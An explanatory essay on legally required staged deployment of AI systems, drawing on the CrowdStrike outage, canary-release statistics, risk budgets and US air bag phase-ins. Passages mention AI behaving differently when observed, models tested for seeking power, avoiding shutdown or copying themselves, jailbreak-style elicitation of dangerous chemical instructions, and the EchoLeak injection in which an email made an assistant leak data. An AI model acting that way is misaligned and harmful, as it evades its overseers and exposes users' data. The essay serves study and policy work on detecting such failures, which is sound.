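# Legally mandated staged deployment as a way to catch AI failures early

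## What staged deployment is and the case for requiring it

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, each of which reaches more users, places or uses than the one before. Between steps, someone examines how the system has behaved and decides whether to continue. Software companies routinely work this way, and AI companies have sometimes done so by choice, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. A law could require staged deployment for highly capable AI systems in order to reveal failures while few people are exposed to them.

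A 2024 failure in ordinary software shows the risk of releasing an update without stages. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting intrusions. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million. The outage grounded flights, cancelled medical procedures and blocked emergency calls. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that September, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, confirmed that the company had been sending such updates to all its customers at once.

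CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new detection template that defined 21 input fields, while the code that fed it supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program did not need to read the missing value. All 12 of the company's automated test cases had a wildcard there, as did the four updates of this type that customers received in March and April. One of the July entries specified a value for the 21st field, which caused the program to read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

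CrowdStrike already staged its other releases. New versions of the Falcon program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The detection updates skipped these steps. CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of them a day to keep up with new attacks, and it classed them as configuration data rather than code. The incident is mixed evidence for staging. A small first stage in July would very probably have contained the damage, since crashing computers are hard to overlook. But the faulty template had been released in stages, as part of the February 2024 version of Falcon, and no stage exposed the flaw because no machine had yet used the 21st field.

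### Canary releases and the terms of staging

The standard precaution against such an outage is a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes it as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result. Engineers compare the part that has the change (the canary) to the rest (the control). *Preproduction Deploys* (2021) describes a typical arrangement in which 1% or 10% of traffic goes to the new version for some minutes. If errors or delays rise unexpectedly, all traffic returns to the old version.

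If a share *f* of requests goes to the new version and a share *p* of those fail, the new version causes failures on *f* × *p* of all requests. In Google's example, a version that fails on 20% of its requests receives 5% of the traffic, so users see a failure rate of 1% instead of 20%. The lower rate also makes the fault harder to detect, because it can be hard to distinguish from errors with other causes unless engineers count the new version's errors separately.

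A *stage* is one step of a staged deployment, with a set limit on who may use the system, where, or for what. CrowdStrike now also releases its detection updates in stages, first to its own machines, then to customers who volunteer as early adopters, and then to general release, though customers can choose to wait longer. *Exposure* is the amount of use a system has had, counted in users, uses, patients or miles. The choice of unit matters because a system can be deployed for months without being used in the way that makes it fail. By July 2024, the faulty template had been on customers' machines for almost five months but had never had the one use that would crash it.

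A *gate* is a decision, based on stated evidence, about whether the next stage may begin, so a date on which access widens regardless of the evidence does not count. *Rollback* means withdrawing a version and restoring the earlier one, which does not necessarily undo the harm. CrowdStrike reversed its update in just over an hour, but crashed machines at first had to be repaired by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of them to come back online.

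Machine-learning engineers have borrowed this vocabulary, with some changes of meaning. *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017), which describes software for running trained models, uses "canary" for sending a new model copies of some requests while users still get their answers from the old one. By the definition above, this is a test rather than a stage, because users never receive the new model's answers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes real canary releases for AI agents, with automatic rollback if the agent leaks data or starts using its tools in abnormal ways. The evidence from ordinary software may only partly carry over. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on canaries concerns software judged by system performance or user engagement. When a model's incoming data shift over time, the baseline moves during the comparison, and the paper notes that there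 has been little formal study of such models.

### How staging differs from other safeguards

Several other safeguards also delay a new product's unrestricted use or set conditions that must be met first. They differ from staging in what they limit, who decides, and what evidence is needed to move to the next step.

| Safeguard | What the limit applies to | Who decides | What opens the next step |
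|---|---|---|---|
| Staged deployment | Users, places or uses | Whoever holds the gate: company, customer or regulator | The record of real use so far |
| Testing before release | All outside use | Usually the developer, sometimes a licensing body | Test results |
| Phase-in | The share of new products that must meet a standard | The regulator, in advance | A date in the schedule |
| Conditional approval | The duration or terms of a permission to sell on incomplete evidence | The regulator | Studies that the seller must supply later |
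| Post-market surveillance | Nothing, since the product is on sale | Company or regulator, if reports warrant action | There is no next step, though reports may lead to a recall |

Phase-in is the easiest to confuse with staging because both involve a rising percentage. In a phase-in, the percentage is the share of new products that must carry a safety improvement, and it rises on schedule whatever happens to the early ones. Conditional approval does involve a later decision based on evidence, but every eligible patient may receive the drug in the meantime.

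Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, describe another policy similar to staged deployment, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company may try a product on a small scale for a limited time under relaxed rules. Unlike mandatory staging, which restricts products that could otherwise launch everywhere, a sandbox admits products that the ordinary rules might keep out. Lu and colleagues warn that products from a sandbox may work poorly at large scale in a different context, and the same could happen after any small first stage.

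Staging is mandatory when a company cannot skip a stage without a serious legal or official consequence. The duty may come from a statute that applies to every developer of a certain kind of system, a condition in a permit that an agency can suspend, or an enforceable order addressed to one company. It may also come from a government request with no formal penalty, if the company cannot easily refuse, for instance because it needs that government's contracts or approvals. A private company can impose something similar. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security firms in its partner programme to update Windows machines gradually and monitor the results, but this is a commercial condition that Microsoft can change at any time.

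### The argument in five premises

The case for a legal mandate depends on five claims:

1. Some serious failures escape testing and appear in limited use.
2. People notice these failures and trace them to the system.
3. Someone then has the power and the will to stop the expansion.
4. The harm done in the meantime is small and reversible.
5. A legal duty achieves this more reliably than companies' own choice.

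Staging stops a failure only if the first three conditions all hold, so it can often fail even if each condition usually holds. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each held in 80% of cases in which the earlier ones held. Staging would then stop about half of serious failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Each condition therefore needs its own evidence, because showing that one holds doesn't show that the others do.

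Software offers good evidence that staged deployment can catch failures that escape testing. Google's engineers accept that some defects will reach users, because a test environment is never identical to the real one and tests do not cover every situation. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users. For AI, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue in *Democratising AI* that wide use reveals applications and misuses that developers could not have tested or imagined, and that pauses between stages give institutions time to adapt.

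Microsoft's cloud service Azure shows how well failures can be noticed and traced to a rollout under favourable conditions. *Gandalf* (2020) describes a system that matches signs of trouble, by place and time, to the software rollouts under way. Over 18 months, no bad rollout of the kind it tracked on Azure's "data plane" caused a high-impact outage in the computing service, and only about one alarm in thirteen was for a sound rollout. But Microsoft was already measuring the machines where those faults occurred.

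Harm from an AI model can occur far from its developer. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the spread of a system, its use, the initial harm and the eventual impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails, breaks into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. The AI company may have a log of the request and the manufacturer may have evidence of the break-in, with nothing to connect the two.

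A canary system can abort a release automatically, and the company loses little by trying again the next day. Even so, Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a canary process that gives unreliable signals. Companies may be less willing to halt an AI launch because doing so can cost far more, especially if a competitor is about to release an equally capable model.

A release can also become impossible to halt. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe a form of gradual release in which early users reach a model only through a hosted service, so every instance can easily be updated or shut down. Nobody can recall a model once it has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. A restricted release can become open by accident. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta gave selected researchers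 the weights of its language model LLaMA, and the weights leaked to the public within a week.

**Small and reversible harm.** The CrowdStrike outage shows that the safety of a first stage depends on which users are in it as well as how many. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, which would be a small canary release. It did so much damage because many of those machines belonged to businesses that run critical services. Some harm also can't be reversed. Google calculates the harm a canary can do by counting failed requests, and explicitly excludes incidents such as data leaks, which a rollback can't repair.

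At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that a faulty update from another security firm, Symantec, had crashed Windows machines in 2007, and that Symantec had then begun to release its updates incrementally. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike knew how to stage a release but still exempted the updates it most wanted to send quickly. A legal duty might close this sort of gap. However, CrowdStrike added stages within three weeks of the outage without a new law, and a statute that covered only "code" would have missed the July update, which was configuration data. Meyers also told the committee that customers who wait for updates risk lacking the latest information about threats.

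### What counts as a catch

A harm counts as a *catch* if a limited stage's monitoring finds it during that stage and the finding stops or changes the expansion. Monitoring includes usage logs, inspections, incident reports required by the stage's rules, and complaints made through a channel set up for the stage. A harm found by a newspaper investigation does not count, even if the investigation appears during the stage, because a mandate deserves credit only for discoveries that the limited stage produced.

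A harm is *missed* if no one acts on it. It is *found late* if someone acts on it only after access has widened beyond the limited stage, even if someone had seen it earlier and let the expansion proceed. If someone acts before access widens, the result is a *catch* if the stage's own monitoring discovered the harm. Otherwise, the harm was *found by other means*. Missed harms leave few records, so any count of them is likely to be too low.

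The *detection lag* is the time between the first harm and its recognition by someone able to act. For the July update it was at most 78 minutes, which is very short. The failure still counts as found late because the update had gone to everyone at the start.

Suppose an AI system drafts discharge letters for hospital patients, and its permit limits it to ten hospitals for three months. The permit requires a pharmacist to check a sample of letters every week, and the health department must approve any expansion. The system sometimes leaves out the dose of a blood thinner.

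It counts as a catch if the pharmacist spots the omission in week five and the department withholds approval until the developer fixes it. The harm is found late if the sample happens to contain only good letters and doctors notice the problem after 400 hospitals have joined. It is also found late if the pharmacist reports the omission in week five but the department approves the expansion anyway, then suspends the system a year later. The harm is missed if patients have strokes that nobody ever connects with the letters.

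Now suppose a patient's daughter notices the missing dose in week five and tells a newspaper, and the department halts the expansion after reading the story. The ten-hospital limit still kept the number of bad letters down, and patients are as safe as if the pharmacist had found the error. But the daughter could also have noticed the error after an unrestricted launch, so her discovery is no evidence that the monitoring works.

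## What a limited stage can and cannot reveal

The case for staging begins with the premise that serious failures appear in limited use. How likely that is depends on how rare the failure is and how much use the stage includes. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, and one use has no bearing on the next. A single use then goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

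1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a rare failure this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−*np*), where *np* is the average number of failures to expect in *n* uses.

A stage needs about 3/*p* uses to have a 95% chance of containing a failure, because the chance of seeing none falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The same arithmetic applies to a clean record. If *n* uses produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster themselves.

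In a *limited preview*, a company first opens a model only to selected customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in 2026. Suppose 20 customers each use a new AI model 1,000 times a day for 13 days. This preview would produce 260,000 uses, which the table compares with two larger amounts of exposure.

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 260,000 uses | In 3 million uses | In 100 million uses |
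|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 23% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.6% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.3% | 3% | 63% |

A 1-in-100,000 failure would very probably occur during the preview, but one ten times rarer probably would not. Even if all 260,000 uses went well, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 87,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a popular model, which might receive 100 million uses a day, would fail more than 1,100 times daily.

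These are the chances that a failure happens, not that anyone notices it. If people recognise only a share *q* of failures, *p* in the formula becomes *p* × *q*. If the 20 customers recognise one failure in ten, their chance of finding the 1-in-100,000 failure falls from 93% to 23%. Doubling *q* through better monitoring therefore improves detection as much as doubling the size of the stage, without exposing anyone else to the system.

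The limit of 3/*n* is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits. Suppose a regulator worries about ten kinds of failure, and none of them occurred in *n* uses. Adding up the ten limits gives 30/*n*. But since the stage had none of these failures, the limit for all ten together is still 3/*n*, and the sum is ten times too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information instead of a deliberately cautious bound, since excessive caution may backfire in later decisions. At a gate, that would mean weighing the stage's record together with test results and the history of similar models. However, such a judgement is harder to write into a statute than a required number of uses, and easier for a company to dispute.

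### Harms that also happen without the system

The rule of three works for failures that clearly come from the system. But many harms have a background rate, meaning they also happen to people who never use the system. In the discharge letter example, suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a serious bleed within a month of discharge, regardless of who writes the letters. Suppose also that AI-written letters that omit the dose of a blood thinner cause one more bleed per 10,000 patients. Among 30,000 patients, about 30 would bleed anyway and 3 would bleed because of the system. A count that averages 30 commonly varies by five or six by chance, so a total of 33 would not look unusual.

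To find the extra bleeds, investigators need a comparison group of similar patients whose letters come from the old process. If *b* is the rate in that group and *a* the rate among patients with AI letters, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, it is about 1.65 million patients per group, or 3.3 million in total. If bleeds had no other causes, 16,000 patients would give an 80% chance of seeing at least one, so the background rate makes the required sample about 200 times larger. Because the difference is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes nearly four times as many patients.

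Drug researchers have long faced this problem. According to a commentary published by INHN, a network devoted to the history of psychiatric drugs, a trial may fail to prove that a drug causes an adverse event unless its sample is large enough to give it at least an 80% chance of doing so. That chance is itself calculated from the researchers' advance guesses about the true rates, which must be correct. A preview with 20 hand-picked customers and no comparison group could reveal a bizarre new failure, but could hardly show that a model had made fraud or depression slightly more common. Inspecting the product directly can sometimes avoid the problem. For example, a pharmacist who reads the letters is looking for missing doses, which have a much lower background rate than bleeds.

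### How much harm a small stage prevents

Staging also limits the damage while people work out what is wrong. Suppose a system receives 100 million uses a day and fails once in a million. After a full release it fails 100 times a day, so if the problem takes 14 days to detect, there are 1,400 failures. In a stage with 1% of the traffic, it fails once a day, or 14 times over the same period.

The comparison supposes that the lag is 14 days in both cases, but a lag usually has two parts. People need some number of cases before they suspect the system, and then time to investigate and act. If *k* is the number of cases, *L* the time to investigate and *u* the number of uses per day, the total number of failures is:

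*k* + *p* × *u* × *L*

Staging reduces only the number of failures that occur during the investigation. Suppose nobody is suspicious until the tenth failure, and the investigation then takes 14 days. A full release reaches its tenth failure in under two and a half hours and has 1,410 by the end of the investigation. The 1% stage has only 24, but it takes ten days to reach the tenth and 24 days in all. If the stage lasts 13 days, access widens during the investigation unless the rules delay expansion until the investigation is finished.

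A stage also reveals failures only by letting some harm occur. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, it must be large enough to produce three on average. Society can bear that when the failure is a wrong answer or a crashed computer. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a stage large enough to reveal it could cause those deaths, so the evidence has to come from another source.

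### Sizing each stage with a risk budget

Companies often choose the size of a stage by habit or rule of thumb. Apple's App Store, for example, offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule for releasing an update. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that sets each stage's size from the results so far. It works like this:

1. The company chooses a way to score each user's outcome, a budget for the total loss it will accept, and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding the budget.
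2. It divides the tolerance among the stages. A 5% tolerance spread evenly over ten stages leaves about 0.5% for each.
3. At each stage it gives the new version to a random group of users and keeps the others on the old version as a control group.
4. The algorithm compares the two groups' averages and variability, and estimates both the effect per user and how much of the budget is gone.
5. It then calculates the largest group that could receive the new version in the next stage while keeping the chance of overspending within that stage's tolerance. The group never exceeds half of the stage's users. If even a small group is too risky, the size is zero and the release stops.

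A control group is necessary because nobody can observe how the same user would have fared with the old version. Uncertainty about the losses makes the stages smaller. As a simplified example, suppose the budget is 500 points of loss and the first 100 users seem to lose one point each. The remaining 400 points would allow 400 more users. But if each user could plausibly lose two points, the first group may have lost 200, and the remaining 300 would allow only 150 more users. As evidence accumulates, the range of plausible losses narrows, and a harmless version can expand quickly.

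Li and colleagues simulated several ten-stage releases 5,000 times each, with 500 users per stage and a 5% tolerance for exceeding the risk budget. In four scenarios, the release exceeded its budget only about 1.2% of the time. In a fifth, where the new version became more harmful at every stage, the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the tolerance because it chose each group's size based on earlier, milder harm. They also compared the algorithm's schedules with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual data were private. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen a schedule roughly like one the algorithm produced when part of the budget was held back for later stages. This similarity suggests the method is practical, but it isn't evidence that the method catches more failures than the data scientists would.

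A regulator could use a risk budget to turn a gate into a numerical rule. In the basic version, though, the loss is a net total across users, so a small improvement for a million people could cancel out a severe injury to one unless the regulator set a separate budget for injuries. The method also requires that harm show up in measured outcomes before the next stage begins, and that the version one user receives not affect another user's outcome.

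### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A limited stage can also provide clues about failures too rare to occur during it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small sample of requests to predict how a language model will behave over a much larger number. The method relies on the randomness in the model's answers. A request for instructions to make a poison may get a refusal 999 times and a useful answer once. The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question, and researchers can estimate it by sending the request many times.

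The researchers start with a sample of, say, 1,000 requests and estimate the elicitation probability of each. They keep the ten highest values, since a few unusually effective requests often account for most of the risk. They then look at how quickly the probabilities rise towards the top of the sample and extrapolate that trend to the size of the full deployment.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. The trend is that, for large *n*, −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The negative logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Two more tenfold steps give 6.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 3.9, or a probability of about 2%. In a deployment with 100,000 such requests, the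 developer should therefore expect one that works about once in 50 attempts, although none in the sample worked more than about once in 1,000.

These values also give the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. Each request has its own failure probability *pᵢ*, which replaces the single rate *p* in the earlier formula, so the chance that every answer is safe is the product of all the (1 − *pᵢ*). Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even if no single request is likely to cause a failure.

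The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote up to 100,000 requests for each. The researchers then used a small set of requests to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes, deployment sizes and models they tried for this measure, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

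A tenfold error is large for a gate, since it can be the difference between a failure that would probably appear in the 20-customer preview and one that probably wouldn't. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to expand. Most of the tests measured how likely the models were to produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but stands in for a much wider range of harmful answers. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the most effective request would succeed more than half the time.

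The same approach worked for some behaviour that involved no hostile user. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

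The paper's most useful suggestion for staged deployment is to run these forecasts continuously. A company could use the highest elicitation probability so far to judge how close a model is to some harmful behaviour, and the trend to estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. It might then stop before the first harm. But the experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample. Even if all 260,000 uses of the preview served as the sample, a forecast for 1,000 times as many uses would cover less than three days at 100 million uses a day. Someone must also name the behaviour in advance, so the method cannot forecast a failure that nobody has thought of.

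### Failures that a clean record can hide

Both the rule of three and the forecasts rely on the first stage being a fair sample of later ones. When it isn't, a long record without failures may be weak evidence about the next stage, and more uses of the same kind may not help.

Early users can differ from later ones in ways that hide failures. If the 20 customers in the example were all software companies working in English, and the model gave dangerous medical advice in Bengali, that failure would not appear in the preview, however long it lasted. The problem is less extreme when a failure depends on how a customer sets up the system. Suppose 1 customer in 100 connects the model to its records in a way that exposes private data. A preview with 20 customers has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including such a customer, regardless of how often they use the model. The 260,000 uses are therefore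 a misleading measure of exposure, as were the months that CrowdStrike's faulty template spent on customers' machines.

Random selection, which Li and colleagues rely on, would make early users resemble later ones. But a company with a potentially dangerous model has good reason to select trusted customers instead, because they are less likely to misuse it and better able to report faults. This makes the first stage safer but less informative about the general public. A later stage with a small random sample of ordinary users could provide some of the missing evidence, provided that whoever approves that stage considers what trusted customers could not have revealed.

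Attackers are the clearest example of users a first stage may leave out. Vetting is meant to exclude them, and those who get in have reason to wait. A criminal who uses a way around a model's safeguards during a preview risks losing it, because the company is watching closely and can fix the flaw before most of the valuable targets have the product. The attack rate may therefore stay near zero until full release and then jump. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who do not adapt their requests to the model's responses. Ordinary use is not a substitute for attacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email make the assistant disclose sensitive data without any click by the user. Millions of normal emails would not have triggered it. Paying security researchers to attack the system during the first stage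 would test it more directly than waiting for criminals.

Some effects appear only at scale. Suppose people use AI agents to negotiate rents, and two agents of the same make tend to push the price up when they meet. If a stage gives the agent to 1% of landlords and 1% of tenants, both sides have it in only 1 negotiation in 10,000, so the stage contains very few of the encounters that cause the problem. Li and colleagues' method excludes such cases because it assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on which version someone else has.

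Social effects can be even harder to see. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide AI evaluation into three layers: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and its wider impact on society. With misinformation, for example, a laboratory test can measure how often a model makes false statements, and a user study can show whether people believe them. Whether the statements weaken public trust in shared media depends on how many people encounter them and on institutions such as fact-checkers. A small stage can provide good evidence on the first two questions but at best early signs on the third, such as the model misleading one group of users more than others.

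A *latent harm* appears only long after the exposure that caused it. For example, an AI coding assistant might insert a security hole that nobody exploits for a year. At the end of a 13-day preview, it would be too early to tell whether any of the 260,000 uses would lead to a break-in, and a larger stage wouldn't change that. A longer stage would help, but it would delay everyone else's access. Looking for early signs of the harm, such as by reviewing a sample of the code for holes, might also help.

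A stage reveals less about a model that changes partway through. If the company updates its model after ten days of a 13-day preview, only the last three days, or 60,000 uses, test the version that goes on to the next stage. Those uses have a 45% chance of revealing a 1-in-100,000 failure, compared with 93% if the model had stayed the same throughout. Fixing a fault found during a stage is also an update, so it makes the earlier evidence less useful for deciding whether the model should advance. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts whether AI laboratories should treat updates much like new models. Of 51 respondents, 41 agreed and 7 disagreed, one of the highest levels of disagreement on any of the survey's 50 proposals. Restarting the stage after every small fix would discourage companies from making fixes, but if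 it never restarted, they could pass it with one model and release another.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, may change even without an update. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* explains that they can store memories and adjust their behaviour through use, and that a small error early in a task can grow into a serious one many steps later. A stage made up of many short trials may therefore reveal little about what happens after months of continuous work. The survey lists monitoring rare events in changing agents among the field's open problems.

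A system that can tell when people are observing it may also behave better during a closely watched stage than it does afterwards.

### What experts expect of staging

Experts rate staged deployment as useful but not among the most effective safeguards. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, out of 303 invited, on 27 measures that AI companies could take. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. About 41% worked in universities and 40% in non-profits, but only 8% in industry.

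| Risk | Agreed that staged deployment would be effective | Agreed that incident reporting and sharing security information would be |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 62% | 91% |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 91% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 58% | 70% |
| Damage to democratic processes | 51% | 72% |

Staged deployment ranked in the middle of the list for bias and democratic processes, and near the bottom for the other two risks. The experts called it technically infeasible in fewer than 2% of ratings, so doubts about its value had little to do with whether companies could do it. When each expert chose the ten measures that would work best together, 41% included staged deployment, compared with about 37% expected if they had chosen at random (10 out of 27). They chose pre-release audits by outside experts most often, at 64%.

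Some of the reasons participants gave for their choices favour staging. They valued step-by-step approaches that stop risks from escalating, and some wanted to slow the arrival of powerful AI capabilities in society. The objections to staging were closer to the problems described above: some harms emerge only at a larger scale or among more diverse users, malicious users may wait for the wider release, and a trouble-free first stage may create false assurance. False assurance could leave regulators or customers worse protected than they would be without staging, if they relax their other precautions because a model has passed its first stage.

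Schuett and colleagues' earlier survey appears much more favourable, with 47 of 51 experts agreeing that AI laboratories should deploy powerful models in stages. But Schuett and colleagues asked what laboratories should do, not how much good it would do, and an average of 85% of experts agreed with each proposal in the survey. Uuk and colleagues asked a harder question, though they told participants to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Even with those assumptions, 38% to 49% of the experts, depending on the risk, did not agree that staged deployment would effectively reduce it.

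## Phase-in schedules for vehicle safety standards

US safety rules often phase in new vehicle features over several years. Some of these phase-ins are decades old, so crash records can show whether phasing in a feature exposed its faults early.

### How a phase-in works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and sets the percentage of each maker's new vehicles that must comply in each production year, which begins in September. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) phased in automatic restraints, which protect people in the front seats without any action on their part. A maker could install either air bags or seat belts that moved into place when the door closed.

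Two later phase-ins covered advanced air bags and electronic stability control. Advanced air bags inflate more gently, or not at all, when a child or small adult is too close. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2005) dates the first stage of the air bag phase-in from September 2003 to August 2006. Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding out of control. NHTSA (2007) required it on all new light vehicles by September 2011.

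| Feature | First year | Second year | Third year | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic restraints | 10% from September 1986 | 25% | 40% | September 1989 |
| Advanced air bags, first stage | 20% from September 2003 | 65% | 100%, counting credits | September 2006 |
| Electronic stability control | 55% from September 2008 | 75% | 95% | September 2011 |

Credits give makers some flexibility. In the two later schedules, a maker that complied early could count the extra vehicles towards a later year's quota. The 1984 rule instead gave credit for the choice of technology, counting a car as one and a half cars if it had air bags or any other system that did not rely on automatic belts. NHTSA calculated in its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) that a maker could therefore meet the first year's 10% quota by fitting air bags to 6.67% of its cars.

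Under Part 585 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, makers report how many vehicles they have built and how many comply. DOT's *Phase-in Reporting Requirements* (2017) describes the advanced air bag reports as a way to help NHTSA determine whether each maker has complied. That purpose does not include tracking injuries. The reports have no use after a phase-in ends, and in June 2026 NHTSA deleted the reporting rules for advanced air bags and several other finished phase-ins, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Drops Old Reporting Requirements* (2026).

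### What phase-ins are for

The usual explanation for phase-ins is that they give makers time to redesign their vehicles and spread the cost. Much of the detail in the schedules fits this explanation. In the advanced air bag schedule, makers with very few models could skip the first two years if all their vehicles complied in the third, since a company with one model can hardly redesign only 20% of its range. NHTSA also phases in changes to its test equipment. When it updated the list of child seats it uses to test air bags, it gave makers a schedule that began with 40% of their vehicles in September 2025.

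The 1984 rule had wider aims. Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Transportation, rejected a requirement for air bags in every car, partly because she feared that people who distrusted them would disable them. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Geier v. American Honda*, a case about a 1987 car without an air bag, says she also wanted carmakers to use a variety of restraints. This would let customers choose and was "the only way to develop definitive data" on whether air bags or automatic belts worked better. The Court's judgment, published by FindLaw, lists similar aims and adds that a mix would give the industry time to overcome air bags' safety problems and high production costs.

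One purpose of the 1984 rule was to collect evidence on which restraint saved more lives, but the schedule did not depend on that evidence. The rule would have cancelled the requirement if states with two-thirds of the US population had passed seat belt laws before April 1989, and this condition did not take into account the safety of the new restraints.

The government had considered something closer to staged deployment. In January 1977, Ford and General Motors agreed to build a combined 440,000 cars with air bags, in a demonstration programme meant to measure the benefits and win over the public. It collapsed that June, when a new Secretary of Transportation ordered automatic restraints for all cars. In 1984 Ford proposed another trial, in which each maker would equip an average of 5% of its cars over four years, but Dole chose the phase-in.

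### The air bag deaths

An air bag must inflate in a fraction of a second, with enough force to injure anyone too close. Regulators knew this by 1984, when Dole noted in her decision that air bags in small cars could injure people not wearing belts, particularly children. In 1991, NHTSA warned parents about using child seats in cars with air bags.

This danger had been unlikely to appear during the phase-in because few cars had passenger air bags. Most makers chose automatic belts, which cost about $40 a car, compared with $320 for air bags across the front seat. The model-year counts in NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) add up to about 830,000 cars with a driver's air bag and only 61,000 with a passenger air bag by the end of model year 1989, when 40% of new cars needed automatic restraints. Passenger air bags later killed children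 at the highest rate in vehicles from model year 1995, with 0.54 deaths per million vehicles per year. At that rate, 61,000 cars would average one such death every 30 years.

The first person known to have been killed by an air bag was a driver who was 4 feet 8 inches tall. She died in Texas in August 1990, almost a year after the requirement had reached 100%, when about 3.3 million vehicles had driver's air bags. The first child killed was an unbelted six-year-old girl, who died in Ohio in April 1993 in a crash that changed the car's speed by only 7 miles per hour. Fewer than 2 million vehicles had passenger air bags at the time.

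| Year of crash | Children killed | Adults killed | New vehicles with passenger air bags, by model year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1 | 4 | 1.3 million |
| 1994 | 5 | 8 | 5.9 million |
| 1995 | 8 | 6 | 10.0 million |
| 1996 | 25 | 9 | 10.2 million |
| 1997 | 31 | 21 | 13.7 million |
| 1998 | 32 | 16 | 14.5 million |
| 1999 | 21 | 3 | 16.1 million |

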